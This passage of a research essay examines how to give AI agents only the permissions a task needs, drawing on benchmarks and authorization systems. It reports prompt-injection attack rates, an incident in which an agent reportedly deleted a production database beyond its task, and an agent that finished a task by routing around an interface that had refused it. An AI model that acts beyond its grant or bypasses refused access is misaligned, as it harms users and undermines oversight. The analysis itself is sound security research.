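Liu and colleagues distinguish between different meanings of a request and different ways of carrying it out more clearly than She and colleagues' formal rule does. They accept different orders of tool calls and different intermediate steps toward the same goal, and for tasks that change something, they check only whether the agent performed the final actions the user asked for. To pass a pair, an agent must complete the clear version and, on the open version, ask or decline without choosing a meaning for the user. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

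On these 30 pairs, 17 models scored between 19.2% and 53.3%. Some of the failures came from the clear versions, so a fairer test of restraint counts only pairs where the model completed the clear version. On those pairs, the models properly held back on the open version 22.0% to 66.9% of the time, so even the best model failed to raise the problem in about a third of cases.

The agent's permissions determine how much harm such a failure can do. If the agent may edit drafts but not send email, the worst result of misreading "finalize" is an unsent message. If it may also send, an unfinished email could go out to customers. Liu and colleagues found no sign that models adjust for the possible harm. Across the whole benchmark, among pairs whose clear version they had completed, models held back properly in 57.2% of tasks that change something and 58.6% of tasks that only produce a report. UnderSpecBench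 likewise found that agents hardly respond to blast radius.

Each model attempted each task once, and there are only 30 pairs, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The three annotators who checked whether the tasks were well designed agreed slightly less often on categories with subjective boundaries, including this one. Some readers, for example, will think that "finalize" obviously means save.

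### Does context settle the meaning?

One could reasonably object that these tests are artificial, because people rarely misunderstand each other this badly at work. If the calendar shows a product review next Thursday, hardly any colleague would read the employee's message as a request to schedule one. The benchmarks leave out much of the background that a colleague would use. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator can use organisational context to identify a target. Liu and colleagues' agents start each task with no history of working with the user.

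The objection is strong in the case of the product review. Suppose the calendar already shows a date in 95% of the cases where the employee means reporting, and in 10% of the cases where they mean scheduling, perhaps because someone has pencilled in a slot. Before the agent looks, the chance that they mean scheduling is 20%. Finding a date lowers it to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 3%, and finding none raises it to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. One look at the calendar nearly settles which meaning is intended, and both meanings require permission to read the calendar anyway.

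Often, though, the agent needs further access to get the context, and interpreting a request can require broader permissions than carrying it out. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. An agent might work out the user's habits by searching years of old mail, but a company would then have to decide whether to allow that search before anyone knew what the task was.

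Context also helps most when the agent shares the user's background knowledge. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that omissions aren't random, because "we often leave out what seems obvious when making a request". An assistant that the employee connected this morning may not know things that would be obvious to a colleague. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that provided software to car-rental businesses. An agent working on a task for the staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, reportedly deleted the live production database and its backups. Any engineer at the company would presumably have known to leave production alone without being told.

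Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, provide some direct evidence of what people leave out. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches for sources and writes a long answer. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 original questions, 45% lacked limits such as a time period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

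Because Wen and colleagues chose only questions that someone had reworded, these figures don't show how often people's first attempts are good enough. They do show that the missing details can matter. When Wen and colleagues removed details like these from benchmark questions, the agents often carried on without asking, and their answers met the original need less well. The agents' search terms drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. If an agent can change things, the request may also leave out a restriction on what the agent is allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats missing restrictions separately from gaps in the goal or the context.

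The objection therefore holds for many everyday requests, probably including most messages about the product review. None of these studies measures how often ordinary requests remain ambiguous after an agent has read the context it is allowed to see, so any estimate is still a guess.

### A hidden intention or none at all

Each task family in UnderSpecBench has one intended action. Ji and colleagues started from an explicit instruction and made it vaguer, but kept the original target for scoring. When the prompt refers only to "the old one", the designers still know which object they mean. The benchmark measures how often agents depart from an intention hidden from them, and it doesn't show that no intention existed. Ji and colleagues concede that an agent may occasionally take a defensible action that their scoring doesn't credit. Some of the drop to 8.6% for the vaguest targets follows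 from the design, because no agent could reliably pick the right object from a description that fits several.

Whether the employee had a definite intention affects what the results imply for least privilege. If the employee knew that they wanted the agent to report an existing date, the task has a smallest set of permissions, but whoever grants the permissions doesn't know what it is. "Needs" then has a fixed meaning, though the grant may not match it. The case against a fixed meaning is stronger if the employee had no definite intention. We can't tell from Wen and colleagues' conversations which is true, since a researcher who adds a time period to the second version of a question may have meant it all along or may have thought of it while reading the first answer.

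Someone may make a request before fully deciding what they mean by it. The employee may be sure that the review has a date and that the team should hear it, but may never have considered whether "my team" includes two contractors who joined last week. Suppose the six direct reports read the team chat and the contractors read only email. The agent then needs permission to send email only if the contractors count as part of the team. If the employee hasn't decided whether they do, the agent can't find out by reading the message or the calendar more carefully.

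## Does extra access nearly always help?

Suppose the employee settles all of this: the six direct reports should hear the date, the agent may get it from any source, and a post in the team chat is enough. An agent that can read only the calendar will usually succeed. If it can also read the mailbox, it will succeed a little more often, because some reviews are never added to the calendar. If extra access nearly always improves the odds, the permissions the task "needs" depend on how often the agent has to succeed.

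### Why an ideal agent can't lose by it

Let V(*G*) be the highest chance of success that any plan has under a grant *G*. Adding permissions to *G* can't lower V because, as with sufficient sets, the agent can ignore them and keep to its old plan. V rises if the new permissions make a better plan possible.

Read access has a further value, because the agent can learn from what it reads before choosing what to do. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that, in standard decision theory, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

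For example, suppose the calendar lists the review for Thursday, but there is a 10% chance that the organiser has since moved it and emailed everyone the new date. Announcing the right date earns 10 points, announcing a wrong one loses 20, and handing the job back to the employee earns 2. An agent that can't read the mailbox should announce Thursday, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average. If the agent can check the mailbox first, it can announce the right date either way and earn 10.

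Skyrms gives the general proof in a few lines in *The Value of Knowledge*. For each possible finding *k* and each action *j*, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of the finding times the expected value of the action given that finding. An agent that acts without looking must choose one action for all findings, so the most it can expect is max_*j* Σ_*k* *g*(*k*, *j*). An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each finding, so it can expect Σ_*k* max_*j* *g*(*k*, *j*), which is never smaller. The two are equal if the same action is best whatever the agent finds.

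Skyrms also notes that the proof assumes looking uses no resources and doesn't change the facts or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. An agent could make a milder version of this mistake if opening the employee's messages marked them as read, so that the employee overlooked one. The proof also assumes that decision makers are certain they will update correctly on the evidence and then choose the best action. In Skyrms's counterexample, a captor is about to insert a worm into your brain that will make you believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. A message with planted instructions can similarly distort the judgment of an agent that reads the mailbox.

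Gathering information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, according to a 1971 result by Hirshleifer cited in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). For instance, colleagues who know that an assistant reads the team chat might stop discussing plans there. For extra access to help reliably, the agent must also be able to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for a cautious agent that works with a range of probabilities if the agent has to act on it.

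Even when all the conditions hold, the two arguments prove only that extra access can't hurt. For example, permission to delete payroll records doesn't help an agent announce a product review. The difficult cases are permissions that make a better plan possible or could change the agent's decision, such as access to a second place where the date might be recorded.

### How often must the agent succeed?

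Suppose the calendar contains the date 90% of the time, email 80% and the chat history 50%, all independently. The agent can already post to the team chat, and it succeeds if it finds the date in at least one of these places. With access to the calendar alone, it succeeds 90% of the time. Adding email raises this to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%, and adding the chat history as well raises it to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 99%.

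The sources the agent needs therefore depend on the quality threshold. At 90% the calendar is enough, and at 99% the agent needs all three sources. At 95% it needs the calendar and either email or chat history. Someone who adds sources in the order above would conclude that email is necessary, but the calendar and chat history together are also enough, reaching exactly 95%. The table gives every minimal set of sources at several thresholds.

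| Required success | Minimal sets of sources | Necessary sources |
|---:|---|---|
| 50% | Calendar, or email, or chat history | None |
| 80% | Calendar, or email | None |
| 90% | Calendar, or email with chat history | None |
| 95% | Calendar with email, or calendar with chat history | Calendar |
| 98% | Calendar with email | Calendar and email |
| 99% | All three | All three |

No grant is sufficient if the required success rate is above 99%. A least set exists only when the required rate is above 95% and no higher than 99%. The employee didn't specify a threshold, and few people do when they make a request. A sensible threshold also depends on what happens when the agent fails. If the agent reports that it couldn't find the date, 90% may be enough, but 90% would be too low if the agent guessed.

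The figures also depend on the sources being independent. If people email the date only when they have also put it in the calendar, adding email leaves success at 90%. If email always has the date when the calendar doesn't, adding it raises success to 100%. Knowing how often each source works on its own isn't enough to tell where in that range the pair falls.

### Three senses of "need"

Saying that an agent needs a permission can mean that the task is impossible without it, that the agent would fall below the quality threshold without it, or merely that the agent would do better with it. The agent can't announce the review without some way of reaching the team. If it must succeed 95% of the time, it would fall short without the calendar. If 98% is enough and it already has the calendar and email, the chat history isn't required but would raise its success rate by one percentage point.

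Least privilege clearly allows a permission the task can't be done without. It can't sensibly allow every permission that makes the result slightly better, because that would often justify granting broad access. Most disagreements will be about how much a permission must improve the result to be allowed, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measure need by running an agent repeatedly in a test environment with and without a tool. They define the tool's necessity as the difference in success rate. The definition also specifies which other tools the agent has, which matters because a tool's value depends on the alternatives. In the example above, the chat history adds 50 points by itself, 5 if the agent already has the calendar, and 1 if it already has the calendar and email.

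In one of their cases, an operations assistant with 47 tools has to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded in 93% of runs. Removing the tool for reading cloud files lowered that to 5%, and removing the tool for creating issues lowered it to 8%. Removing the right to run terminal commands made no measurable difference, although the agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of its runs. Without the terminal, the agent read a copy of the logs. An administrator who looked only at usage records would have concluded that the agent needed the terminal.

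*Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks in a simulated digital life, includes tasks that are impossible without particular access. On tasks that rely on the user's activity history, the success rate was 21% with the history and zero without it. On tasks that span several services, it was 24% with the necessary tools and zero without them. Access was therefore necessary for these tasks, but the agent still failed about four times in five when it had it. The results don't show that broad access helps in general, because the designers built these tasks to depend on it.

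### Real models can do worse with more

A language model can't ignore a spare tool as completely as the ideal agent can. The harness normally describes each tool in the text the model reads, so a new tool changes the model's input even if the model never calls it.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, measured how an unneeded tool affects models' answers to 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Six models answered 98.2% correctly without tools. When each model had one related tool that it didn't need, such as a lookup service for astronomical data, the figure fell to 63.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. In one answer it no longer named the instrument that measures wind speed and said it could only provide weather information, apparently treating the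 tool's purpose as a limit on its own job. Two of the six models were barely affected, and a one-sentence instruction recovered most of the lost answers, so the effect is probably fixable and specific to certain models.

Results like this concern what a model can see rather than what it is allowed to do. A harness can hide a tool by leaving its description out of the prompt, even though the agent still has permission to use it.

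*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* (2025) reports that giving GitHub's coding assistant all of its roughly 40 built-in tools at once lowered its success on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points. The agent ignored instructions, misused tools and called ones it didn't need. GitHub cut the list to 13 core tools and sorted the rest into four groups that the model can open as needed. This made the assistant faster and more accurate, but it did little to enforce least privilege, because the agent could still reach the other tools and the 13 core tools included the terminal.

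Hiding tool details can also lower an agent's success rate. In one *Claw-Anything* experiment, the prompt gave only a short description of each tool, and the model had to look up the details before using it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 26.7% of tasks this way, compared with 43.0% when it saw full descriptions from the start. It could use the same tools in both conditions.

Two studies come closer to testing the grant itself, by comparing an agent that had only tools known to be enough for the task with one that had many more. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had people write 250 tasks and record the smallest set of tools each required. Its wider set had more than 220 tools. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) used questions about data tables and took the smaller set from a solution that had worked. Its wider set had 100 tools.

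| Model | Test | Success with known sufficient tools | Success with wider set |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | *MCPVerse* | 44.8% | 53.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | *MCPVerse* | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | *MCPVerse* | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | *MCPVerse* | 56.6% | 52.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | *InData*, easy | 92.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | *InData*, easy | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| xLAM-1B | *InData*, easy | 42.8% | 11.1% |

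More capable models tended to benefit from the wider set, while small ones did much worse with it. The gains in *InData* may be somewhat inflated, because K and colleagues kept only questions that gpt-oss-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B had solved with hints. On hard questions, gpt-oss-120B gained almost nothing. Even strong models didn't always benefit from more tools. When Lei and colleagues raised the number of tools to over 550, Claude-4-Sonnet's success rate fell to 44.2%.

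In one of their cases, Claude-4-Sonnet had the tools for the intended route but supplied an access token in the wrong format, got an authorisation error and gave up. With the wider set of tools, it made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool for fetching data and finished the task. This is the kind of gain the more-options argument predicts. A security reviewer might object, however, because the agent succeeded by going around the interface that had refused it.

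Other measurements are just as mixed. In *MCP-Universe* (2025), connecting unrelated services, which brought the total to 94 tools, cut Claude 4 Sonnet's success on navigation tasks from 22.2% to 11.1%. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed about the same when irrelevant tools raised the total from 10 to 128, the most its provider allowed. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as the number of tools grows, but that models handle this better if their training included large sets of tools. All of these models are now old, and extra tools may affect newer ones less.

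In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave tools to agents that could already operate a computer by clicking and typing. The success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. Much of this improvement probably comes from needing fewer steps. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes at least four steps with the mouse and one with a tool. An agent that controls the screen may already be able to do most of what the tools do, so adding them can raise its success rate a lot while giving it little new authority.

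The free-information argument is about data, and *Eta Given Delta* (Iskandar and Gamez, 2026) varied which data agents could read. Coding agents tried to repair 25 faults with access to system logs, the developers' chat and the issue tracker, then with only the logs, then with none of the three. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 8, 9 and 6 faults respectively, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 9, 9 and 5. The logs seem to have helped, while the chat and issue tracker added nothing, though with only 25 faults a difference of one repair means little. Iskandar and Gamez suggest that discussions and old specifications can mislead an agent about where the fault is.

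Giving an agent more information also doesn't ensure that it will act on it. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, DeepSeek opened a relevant source for 96.5% of its targets and succeeded on 48.3%. Astra opened one for 85.1% but succeeded on 61.6%, because it more often acted on what it had opened. Since this comparison is between models rather than sets of permissions, it provides little evidence of what either model would lose with less access.

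The experiments don't support the claim that extra access nearly always helps. Extra access helps when it gives the agent something it lacked or a way around an obstacle, and most access does neither. Luo and colleagues cut the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 across three benchmarks, and success fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But one useful extra permission is enough to create the threshold problem, and access to the mailbox could easily be one for an agent that has to find a date.

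The experiments also complicate the definition of a minimal set. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the calendar alone, less than 90% with any two of the three sources because conflicting dates confuse it, and 92% with all three. If the threshold is 90%, a reviewer who tries removing each source in turn from the full set will conclude that the set is minimal, because every removal makes it insufficient, even though the calendar alone would be enough. The permissions a task needs also depend on the model. On easy *InData* questions, gpt-oss-120B passed a 90% threshold but not a 95% threshold with the tools that were supposed to be sufficient, and xLAM-1B wasn't close to either.

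### Stopping where the risk outweighs the gain

One reply is that an organisation doesn't have to pick a threshold, because it can keep adding permissions as long as each brings more benefit than risk. Suppose finding the date is worth 100 points, and the expected harm from letting the agent read a source is 1 point for the calendar, 5 for email and 4 for the chat history. The net value, which is expected benefit minus expected harm, is 90 − 1 = 89 for the calendar alone, 98 − 6 = 92 for the calendar with email, 95 − 5 = 90 for the calendar with the chat history, and 99 − 10 = 89 for all three, so the best grant is the calendar with email.

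This is a reasonable way to decide, and it gives a definite answer unless two grants tie, but it finds the best grant rather than the smallest. The best grant would include all three sources if finding the date were worth 1,000 points, and only the calendar if it were worth 10. If it were worth 1 point, the best grant would be empty and the agent shouldn't attempt the task. So the best grant can include a permission the agent could do without, or omit one the task requires. An organisation that follows this rule isn't keeping to the minimum that the six security agencies advise, though it may serve Saltzer and Schroeder's aim of limiting damage better than a literal minimum would.

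The system that Luo and colleagues built looks for grants whose predicted success rate meets a threshold that someone has to choose. Among these, it prefers the ones that let an attacker who controls one tool reach the smallest share of the high-risk tools. When the researchers varied the threshold between 62% and 78%, actual success ranged only from 76.4% to 79.1%, while the attacker's reach ranged from 14.2% to 21.8%, so the last few points of success added considerable risk.

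Estimating the harm is harder than measuring success. Luo and colleagues also ran 486 attacks in which outside data contained planted instructions. The agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access and 6.1% with the reduced grants. These figures apply only when an attack is under way, and don't measure how often attacks happen or how much damage they do.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the missing numbers. Suppose a fraction *q* of tasks come under attack, and a successful attack does *L* times as much harm as a completed task does good. The reduced grants give up 1.2 completed tasks in every 100 and prevent about 52 successful attacks in every 100 attempts. They are therefore better when 0.521*qL* > 0.012, which means *qL* must be more than about 0.023. If one task in 1,000 comes under attack, *L* must be more than about 23.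 If one in 100,000 does, *L* must be more than about 2,300. This is only an illustration, because the success and attack rates come from different sets of tasks.

A company whose private mail leaked could easily lose more than 2,300 times the value of announcing a meeting, so choosing between full access and a much narrower grant may not require precise estimates. Deciding whether to add the chat history for one more percentage point does require them, and hardly anyone has estimates that good. The employee would also struggle to make them alone, because much of the harm from a leaked chat history would fall on the colleagues who wrote it.

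## Can the right permissions be read off the request?

The employee's message about the product review reaches the assistant as text, so a program could read it first and work out which permissions to give the assistant. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed an early version of this, in which software translates ordinary language into structured permissions with people still involved. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this is now practical for every task. Companies give staff permissions by role because changing a person's access for each job would take too much time and coordination, but an agent's task is already machine-readable, so a small model can choose the permissions almost immediately.

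### From text to credential

Such a system works in four steps. For the product review, the software would first split the message into two actions, finding a date and telling a group of people. It would then match these actions to permissions. A classifier might score reading the calendar at 0.9, posting to chat at 0.8, reading email at 0.4 and sending email at 0.3, and the software would keep the permissions that score above 0.5. Next, an authorization server would issue a credential that covers only those two permissions and expires when the task ends. Finally, the calendar and chat services would check the credential at every call. The mail service would reject the agent's calls even if planted instructions had taken control of the agent.

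The last two steps don't require software to understand the request. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a service checks each action and resource against the agent's credential before carrying out the action, but the researchers supplied the permitted actions for each task themselves. Under the IETF's draft internet standard *OAuth Mission* (2026), a credential tied to an approved task is enough for low-risk work, but an agent that takes consequential actions on its own also needs a check on each action.

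Matching a request to permissions is the difficult step. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) limits the damage from a bad match with a rule that a request can narrow what an administrator has allowed but never widen it. A request to "show records from the past period" gives no reason to export or delete anything, so the agent loses both abilities for that session. Ruling out permissions like these is often easy, but choosing among the rest is harder. For example, if the agent is asked for the date of a product review, either the calendar or the mailbox could be relevant.

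### Noyan's evaluation

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested the idea on 600 requests that staff at a fictional software company, TechCorp, might send to an agent. A written policy sets out the tools and usual work of six departments, and there are 15 permissions, such as reading the database or sending external email. A language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it required.

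One expert reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's choices. The reviewer and the model chose exactly the same permissions for 68.3% of these requests. They agreed on 97.1% of the individual yes-or-no decisions, but many of those were easy, because a typical task needs only two to four of the 15 permissions. The same reviewer then re-examined the 20 disputed decisions, this time with the model's justifications, and judged that the reviewer's own label was wrong in 10, the model's was wrong in 8, and 2 were ambiguous. After these corrections, exact matches rose to 85.0%.

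Independent relabelling gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Kappa rose to 0.967 after the reviewer read the model's reasons and made corrections. Noyan's evaluation wrongly cites the higher figure as the result of independent relabelling.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, as a classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six worked examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies. For both language models, the confidence threshold for granting a permission was higher if the permission was risky than if it was harmless. In the table, precision is the share of grants that agree with the labels, averaged over the 15 permissions.

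| Classifier | Tasks missing a labelled permission | Tasks with a surplus permission | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies | 43% | 33% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% | 0.897 |

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that such a system should be allowed to block access in a real company only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a required permission and precision was at least 0.90. Neither language model met both conditions at any of six confidence settings. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a required permission. When Noyan used a fixed list of approved cases to decide about external email, precision was 0.940 and 18% of tasks still lacked a required permission.

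Noyan nevertheless concludes that least privilege for individual tasks is feasible, largely because of how much access the system removed. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and compared the system with an agent that always holds all 15. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Removing a permission that the task required also raises this score, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. With both layers, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission on their label. A third layer, which forbids risky combinations such as reading the database and making web requests, made no difference while the classifier was working.

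"Feasible" is fair if it means that cheap software can remove most of the access a task plainly doesn't involve, but not that a company could switch the system on and leave it running. Noyan calls the system only "potentially deployable".

Noyan acknowledges several limits. The requests are synthetic, only 100 of them test the classifier, and none is malicious. The training and test requests come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have memorised each department's habits. It also reads only the opening request. An agent asked to triage an alert may seem to need only the issue tracker, then learn from the ticket that it must read some code and run it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding authorization at each tool call instead of relying on broad trust at the start. That would help in the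 alert example, though something would still have to judge whether running the code is part of the task.

No agent attempted the 100 tasks, so a "missing" permission is one that the label includes and the prediction omits. An agent might have managed without it. Noyan attributes the remaining surplus mainly to coarse permissions, especially the one for reading the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive data and accounts for a quarter of surplus grants at the recommended setting. Coarse permissions don't explain the missing permissions, which are spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15. Some errors of both kinds could reflect workable ways of doing the task that the label leaves out, but the published error rates count these together with plain mistakes.

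### Where the correct answers come from

Each TechCorp request has one correct set of permissions, so a second workable set counts as an error. In at least one case, Noyan's policy made one set correct when another would also have worked. Some early labels had the agent read customer records in Salesforce, although the company copies the same records to its data warehouse. Noyan then added a rule to the policy that the agent should query the warehouse, and the model relabelled the requests accordingly.

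In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) chose the permissions first and created the tasks afterwards. For their dataset, ASTRA, they picked one to three tools at random from one of 12 real servers, then had GPT-4o write realistic tasks that would indirectly require those tools. They treated those tools as the correct answer, whether or not others would have worked. In Toucan, a second dataset they prepared for comparison, some servers offered identical tools, and they removed the duplicates because redundancy "can break task-tool matching". This makes the test cleaner, but redundancy is common in offices, where a meeting date may appear in both a calendar and an email.

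In El Helou and colleagues' system, the agent requests particular tools and an authorization server compares each one with the user's original words. The better of their two methods asks a language model whether the tool is suitable for the task. On ASTRA's test tasks, it approved 99% of correct tools when the task needed one, 82% when it needed two and 57% when it needed three. An agent that needs three tools cannot finish the task if it lacks any of them. If the errors were independent, all three would be approved only 0.57³ = 19% of the time, which is close to the 22% implied by the reported combined failure rate of 78%. On three-tool tasks from Toucan, the method approved 86% of correct tools, probably because those tasks often list their actions one by one.

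Judging each permission separately can't determine which ones to grant for the product review, even if every judgment is right. All four permissions are suitable, so an agent that requested all four would get them. Asking whether each one is necessary would leave the agent with no permissions, because none of the four is necessary.

*CAPMAS* (2026) reuses ASTRA along with another dataset, so it also relies on ASTRA's one labelled set of tools per task. Its best model retrieved the complete labelled set for about 91% of requests, in 17 milliseconds, while selecting at most 10 of 3,176 tools. No ASTRA task has more than three labelled tools, so the model can retrieve the complete set for a task and still select at least seven extra tools.

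*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorizing exact operations instead of permissions. OAuth, the usual standard for letting an application act for a user, can give an agent the right to transfer money, but its scopes don't record that the user wanted to send $100 to Bob. In the paper's system, PAuth, a language model at each service translates the request into a short program. The service uses the program to determine which calls to expect, and refers any other call to the user. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi balance, Citi signs the balance and the paying bank checks that the payment is a quarter of it.

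In PAuth, Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. With the original wording, 71 of 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. After they rewrote the vague requests, all 100 did. PAuth stopped all 634 improper calls with either wording. One original request was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the permissions could be read off that request only after they rewrote it to name two channels.

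Two PAuth authors checked the expected calls for all 100 tasks and found nothing missing or extra. PAuth allows for different calls when the request contains a condition, but not for a route that the model left out of its program. Because each service writes its own program, the calendar service could in principle expect the date to come from the mailbox while the mail service expects it to come from the calendar. Either plan could be a good one, but both services would refuse to give the agent the date until the user stepped in. Two services running the same model would probably agree on the route.

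Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe two other systems that use more than the request. Conseca, from Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), derives a policy from context that the system designates as trusted. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), by Wu, Yang and colleagues, presents a system that learns what users prefer to share in a given situation. Only the user is entitled to state that preference, but it can differ from what the task needs. For example, an employee may happily let an assistant search the whole mailbox for a date that is in the calendar.

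Some benchmark designers exclude competing answers. Xu gives the example of FORTIS, which tests whether agents pick more powerful skills than they need. Its designers arranged the available skills so that every task has a unique minimum. The reviewers of a similar test, ToolPrivBench, discarded cases where it was unclear which tool carried more privilege. Even so, FORTIS's annotators disagreed on 7 of 200 labels, mostly about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones was the true minimum.

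### Scoring a grant that works

Suppose the label for the product review lists permission to read the calendar and post to chat, and a system grants permission to read email and post to chat. Exact matching marks this grant as wrong because calendar access is missing and email access is surplus, although the agent can find the date in the email thread and post it. The next table shows scores for this grant and some others against the same label. F1, a common score that combines both kinds of error, equals 2*c*/(2*c* + *m* + *s*), where *c* is the number of correct permissions, *m* the number missing and *s* the number surplus.

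| Grant | Missing | Surplus | F1 | Can the agent do the task? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Read calendar, post to chat | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Read email, post to chat | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Read email, send email | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Read calendar | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| All four | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | Yes |

Permission only to read the calendar scores higher than permission to read email and post to chat, although the agent then cannot send anyone a message. The email-only grant scores zero, even though it is enough for the task. A company may have good reasons to keep the agent out of the mailbox, but those reasons concern risk, and the scoring counts choosing email as a failure to understand the task. Xu proposes reporting separately whether the agent chose a minimal grant and which one it chose, with measures of how much access each grant gives.

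High agreement between labellers doesn't solve this, because agreement measures how far people share a habit of doing the task one way. If two people both assume that dates come from the calendar and announcements go in the chat, they will choose the same label every time. Their kappa over many such requests could be 1, but the task would still have four minimal sets. If two other people know about all four sets and each picks one at random, they will match only a quarter of the time, even though neither is ever wrong.

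A different test would show whether a label is the least set. The tester first confirms that the labelled permissions are enough for the task, then withholds each one in turn while granting every other available permission. If the task becomes impossible every time, each labelled permission is necessary and the label is the least set; otherwise it isn't. For the product review, the agent could still do the task through the mailbox when the calendar was withheld, so the label fails at the first attempt. A TechCorp label with three permissions would take four checks. Noyan's labelling didn't include this test. With a real agent, each check would need repeated runs, and a failure could just mean that the agent had missed a workable plan.

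### Scoring what the agent does

Zhou and Zhang propose a benchmark that defines correct authorization without prescribing one plan. Each task would come with an explicit grant and independently written rules about the effects the agent may have. A program would record what the agent reads, sends and changes, and any plan that completes the task within the rules would pass. For the product review, the rules might say that the six direct reports receive the right date, nobody else receives anything and the calendar does not change. The agent could pass with any of the four minimal sets.

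An agent with all four permissions could also pass if it didn't misuse them. Zhou and Zhang therefore also want to count unused permissions and to test agents under conditions such as a timeout or a withdrawn approval. They would count false denials, in which a system blocks a plan that the rules permit, and record how often the system interrupts the user. Comparisons need both measures because a system can avoid every improper grant by asking the user about every call, and one that asks less often may be blocking useful work.

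Some recent tests give a partial answer. *Permission Denied* (2026), which gives coding agents strict security policies, first looks for at least one solution that the policy allows. When an agent reached the goal but failed the automatic test, the researchers reviewed the test and could broaden it if it was too specific. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a model trained to limit its helpers' access gave them fewer tools and files than the untrained version did, and the helpers still finished a review of a land boundary. This shows that the narrower access was sufficient, but not that it was minimal.

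*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks that have the same request, policy and tools but differ in one fact stored in the company's systems, such as whether a customer has given consent. A program that reads only the request must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. These tasks test what an agent is allowed to do, which can differ from what it needs, but a system that issues credentials has to get both right.

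Someone still has to write the rules about effects. If those rules count reading private mail as an effect to avoid, the two minimal sets that use the mailbox fail and the two that use the calendar pass. This puts the decision about the mailbox in writing, where people can argue about it, instead of hiding it in a label.

### Routine work and company rules

A written rule can make a label correct. Suppose the employee's company requires assistants to look up meetings in the calendar and announce them in the team chat. Permission to read the calendar and post to chat is then the smallest set among the plans the company allows, and a classifier that predicts it is correct. TechCorp's rule about the data warehouse does the same for customer records. Such a rule is worth writing for a job that staff repeat every week, and people will soon notice if the agent lacks a permission. A lot of office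 work is probably like this, although none of these studies measures how much.

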